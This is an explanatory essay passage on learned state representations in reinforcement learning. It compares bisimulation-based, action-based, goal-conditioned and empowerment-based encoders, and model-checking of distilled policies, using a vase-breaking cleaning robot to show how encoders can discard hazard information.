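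In Zhang and colleagues' driving experiment, a map of the agent's latent states shows scenes with an obstacle on the right grouped together, whether the obstacle is a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. They call the differences between these obstacles irrelevant to the task, which is true under their reward because the penalty for a collision depends only on the force of the impact. But a designer who would rather the car hit a wall than an occupied vehicle needs an encoder that distinguishes the two.

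### A vase in the hall

Suppose a vase stands in the hall of the five-room building on some days. The robot can drive straight to the charging room and break the vase, or take a detour that adds one step. It still earns 1 for every step in the charging room and nothing elsewhere. The vase changes neither the reward nor where each action leads, so under the exact bisimulation metric the distance between the hall with the vase and the hall without it is zero. If the vase slowed the robot down, the distance would be positive, but only because of the delay.

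Better training would not help, because the closer an encoder comes to the exact metric, the less it records about the vase. Self-prediction and reward prediction don't require an encoder to give the two halls the same representation, and reconstruction may keep information about the vase if the vase covers enough pixels.

### What DBC kept in a maze

In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) ran DBC's released code in a two-dimensional maze where the agent observed its x and y coordinates and five random numbers. They measured how much the latent state varied with each kind of input.

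One maze experiment compared two rewards. The first was the negative distance to a goal at (10, 10), which depends on both coordinates, so the agent gets −12.2 at (3, 0) and −7.1 at (3, 9). The second was the negative distance to a target value of x, so these two positions earn the same reward. With the second reward, the latent state became much less sensitive to y. Some sensitivity would still be correct, since the maze's walls can make y affect how soon the agent reaches the target. But an agent that later had to reach a particular point would lack much of the information it needed.

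The random numbers had little influence on the latent state when they were independent from one step to the next, but significantly more when they were correlated over time. Bastankhah and colleagues attribute this to DBC's dynamics model, whose predictions varied with the correlated noise much as the latent states did.

Correlation matters because the target in the distance loss depends on the predicted next states. Suppose two observations differ only in noise, and their latent states are 1 apart. If the noise is independent at each step, the model predicts the same next state for both, so the target distance is 0. If 95% of the difference carries over to the next step, the predictions are 0.95 apart and the target is 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94. The exact metric is zero in both cases, but in the second case the loss pushes the latent states together only weakly at each update.

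DBC can therefore discard a coordinate that a later task needs and still keep noise. This evidence comes from one small maze and one early method, which has also performed poorly in other studies when its input was a list of numbers.

### Correcting the reward later

Suppose the designers notice the broken vases and add a penalty of 5 for each one. They keep the old encoder frozen and train a new policy on its output. With γ = 0.9, driving straight from the hall is worth 9 before any penalty, and the detour is worth 8.1. If a vase is present on 10% of trips, the average penalty for driving straight is 0.5, which leaves 8.5. The encoder's output doesn't show whether a vase is present, so the best policy drives straight every time and breaks every vase in its way. A policy with that information would take the detour only when a vase is present and average 8.91. Raising the penalty above 9 would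 protect the vases, but the robot would then take the detour on every trip.

The remedy is to retrain the encoder as well, which requires the original observations. DBC's replay buffer stores images, so the designers could recalculate rewards for old records if the images show whether a vase broke. They could not do this with a log that contained only latent states.

The same loss affects monitoring, because a program that reads hazards from the latent state can't recover a distinction that the encoder has removed. In the vase example, the best such monitor would report a 10% chance of a vase on every trip. Something similar may have happened in Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, where the controller that read the agent's penultimate layer apparently could not detect coins, although that agent did not use a behavioural metric. A safety monitor with its own access to the camera avoids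 this problem.

### Keeping what the agent can control

Some methods define similarity without relying on a single task's reward. Toso and colleagues removed the reward term from their metric. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues, 2024) replaces that term with a measure of what the agent can control. Its *action-bisimulation* encoder learns in two stages from random actions, without any rewards.

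First, an encoder ψ learns from inverse dynamics alone, with a penalty that keeps its output small so that it retains little besides what identifies the action. A second encoder then learns the distance

d(s, t) = (1 − c) ‖ψ(s) − ψ(t)‖₁ + c E[ W(d)(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

E is an average over all actions, and c controls how far into the future the metric extends. A wall affects the first encoder's output only when the agent is next to it, because the wall doesn't change the result of an action until then. The second term extends this to walls further away. In a grid world, adding a distant obstacle changed the second encoder's output but not the first's. When the agent was confined to a corridor, obstacles outside the corridor did not affect the second encoder's output.

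Agents that started with this encoder learned faster than the alternatives in a grid, a point maze and Habitat, a simulator built from scans of real buildings. The advantage was greatest when video played behind the maze. Final performance was much the same as with the first encoder alone (0.775 and 0.772 in Habitat).

An action-bisimulation encoder can still miss hazards. It leaves out the goal because the agent can't control where the goal is, so Rudolph and colleagues have to let the encoder change once rewards are available. They also warn that inverse dynamics may not capture everything the agent controls. If a corner of the screen displayed the last action, the encoder could identify the action from that corner and ignore the rest of the image. Similarly, the robot's own movement already reveals which action it took, so nothing forces the encoder to record whether the vase broke.

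### Using many goals instead of one reward

Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, keep rewards but define a separate one for each goal, which is 1 for reaching that goal and 0 otherwise. Their metric compares pairings of a current state with a goal, so closing a red drawer in one scene can be similar to closing a blue drawer in another.

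One encoder, φ, gives each pair of a state s and a goal g a code. A second, ψ, encodes single states and learns to satisfy ψ(g) − ψ(s) = φ(s, g). If someone demonstrates a task in one scene, adding the code for the demonstration's start and goal to the code of a new scene gives an estimate of the code of the corresponding goal there.

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues prove that these codes are sufficient to learn an optimal policy for any reward that depends only on the state, provided that every state can be a goal and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. A hall with an intact vase and one with a broken vase would then be different goals, so the encoder would have to distinguish them. But it would also have to distinguish views that differ only in distractors, such as clouds. Restricting the goals allows the encoder to ignore distractors, but the guarantee then no longer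 covers whatever the goals leave out.

The experiments used restricted goals. A simulated robot arm had to move a drawer or press a button in scenes with up to four objects irrelevant to the task. A vase would have counted as one of these irrelevant objects. The agents learned from 50,000 recorded transitions, and the table shows their success rates in new scenes, averaged over five seeds.

| Encoder | Drawer | Drawer with video | Button and drawer | Button and drawer with video |
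|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned bisimulation | 53.3% | 44.8% | 44.0% | 32.2% |
| Goal-conditioned DBC | 26.9% | 26.1% | 35.8% | 25.5% |
| Reconstruction (VAE) | 46.3% | 26.1% | 52.2% | 11.5% |
| Contrastive (CPC) | 30.5% | 20.7% | 36.3% | 15.4% |
| Contrastive (CURL) | 25.9% | 28.3% | 38.2% | 19.8% |

Goal-conditioned bisimulation did best in both tests with video, while reconstruction did best on the button and drawer without it. When the agents saw an analogous task instead of an image of the goal, goal-conditioned bisimulation succeeded in 40.3% of attempts without video, compared with 28.0% for the next best method. None of these tests introduced a different kind of reward, such as a penalty for knocking something over, so they don't show how much of the theoretical guarantee holds in practice.

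### Keeping whatever reveals the agent's behaviour

Bastankhah and colleagues propose a third alternative based on *empowerment*, which measures how many different behaviours an observer could tell apart from their results. The agent learns a set of skills that lead to distinguishable outcomes, and a second network infers which skill the agent used from the starting state and a later state. The encoder for the later state therefore keeps whatever reveals the agent's behaviour. A broken vase shows that the robot drove through the hall without a detour, so recording it helps identify the skill even though the vase isn't part of any reward.

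Under certain conditions, this encoder provably distinguishes any two states that differ in a *control-relevant* feature, meaning one that the agent can change or that affects what its actions do. These features must change deterministically, and the agent must be able to reach any two states from some common starting point in a fixed number of steps. The encoder's output is then sufficient for any reward that depends only on those features.

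In experiments with a point maze, a four-legged robot and a simulated kitchen, the latent state varied at least about 1,000 times more with control-relevant inputs than with noise. A linear probe recovered both coordinates in the maze almost perfectly. New policies trained on the frozen encoders earned much more reward than policies that received the noisy observations directly.

The theorem doesn't cover some hazards. For example, a robot may have no control over a smoke alarm's warning light, and the light may have no effect on how the robot moves. The encoder can then discard information about the light, even if the designers later want the robot to stop when it comes on.

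The code can also hide a hazard when an action's outcome is random. In one of the paper's counterexamples, two states each offer an action that always leads to outcome J and another that always leads to L. A third action leads to J with probability 0.2 from the first state and 0.5 from the second. The most distinguishable skills never use the third action, so both states get the same code. If J were a collision, the code would not show that the third action is 30 percentage points more likely to cause one in the second state.

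Collecting the training data can be dangerous too. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, under an optimal set of skills, every outcome the agent can reach has a nonzero probability. For the cleaning robot, this includes breaking the vase, so such training should happen in a simulator.

### Checking a small model of the agent

Discarding detail can also make an agent easier to verify. Programs called *model checkers* can calculate the probability that a policy ever reaches a failure state, but they need a complete, finite model of the environment. A neural network acting on continuous observations in an unknown environment has no such model. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) builds one from the agent's experience.

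1. A trained agent acts in the environment. The program records states, actions, rewards and *labels*, which mark facts such as "failure".
2. An encoder turns each state into a short string of bits. The program learns how these latent states change and what rewards they give, along with a simpler policy that imitates the original agent.
3. A model checker analyses the simpler policy in the latent model.
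4. The latent model's measured errors limit how far the result can be from the truth in the real environment.

The method reserves some bits for labels, so two states with different labels can't share a code, whatever the reward. A label for broken vases would therefore preserve the information that DBC can discard. But someone has to think of the vase in advance and supply a way to detect when it breaks.

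Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, give the central bound as

average d(s, φ(s)) ≤ (L_R + γ L_P) / (1 − γ)

The left side is the average bisimulation distance between a real state and its latent version. L_R and L_P are DeepMDP's losses for reward prediction and self-prediction, averaged over the states that the simpler policy visits. Rewards don't matter for an event such as reaching a failure state, so the average error in the event's discounted probability is at most γL_P / (1 − γ). Discounting gives later failures less weight.

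Unlike DBC's worst-case bound, this one uses quantities that developers can estimate, but it still requires very accurate models. With γ = 0.99 and L_P = 0.001, the failure probability could be wrong by about 10 percentage points on average. Reducing this error to one percentage point requires an L_P of about 0.0001. Delgrange and colleagues' 2021 formula gives about 22,000 steps for estimating the losses to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, and about 219 million for 0.0001.

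Randomness makes the practical estimate worse. Measuring L_P directly is intractable, so the method measures an upper bound, 1 minus the probability the model gave to the latent state that followed. If the next state depends on a fair coin toss, this upper bound is 0.5 even for a perfect model. If 1% of steps involve such a toss and the rest are perfectly predictable, the estimate is 0.005, and with γ = 0.99 the bound on the failure probability is about 50 percentage points.

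An average can also hide rare dangers. Suppose a robot is about to fall down a staircase in one step out of 1,000 and is safe the rest of the time. A model that merged these states and always predicted a fall with probability 0.001 would have an L_P of only about 0.002, yet its prediction at the top of the stairs would be almost completely wrong. A second bound covers individual states that share a code, but it multiplies the average bound by 1/ξ(s) + 1/ξ(t), where ξ is the share of time the policy spends in each state. For two states that each occur once in 1,000 steps, that factor is 2,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare states, where accidents often happen.

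The 2021 method was also hard to train. In a pole-balancing test with an ordinary replay buffer, the encoder ended up using only two latent states, too few to show which pole positions were dangerous. Replaying records from rarely used latent states more often helped prevent this. The 2023 method builds L_R and L_P into its training objective. Delgrange and colleagues report that it distilled policies up to ten times faster and generally produced better latent models. The simpler policies matched the originals and sometimes outperformed them. They also used the latent models to verify properties of the time until failure, which shows that such checks are feasible for policies learned by deep reinforcement learning.

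The guarantee applies to the simpler policy, so the developers have to deploy that policy. It also applies only to the environment where they measured the errors. If someone rearranges the building, the robot may spend more time near the stairs, and the developers have to measure the errors again before relying on the earlier result.
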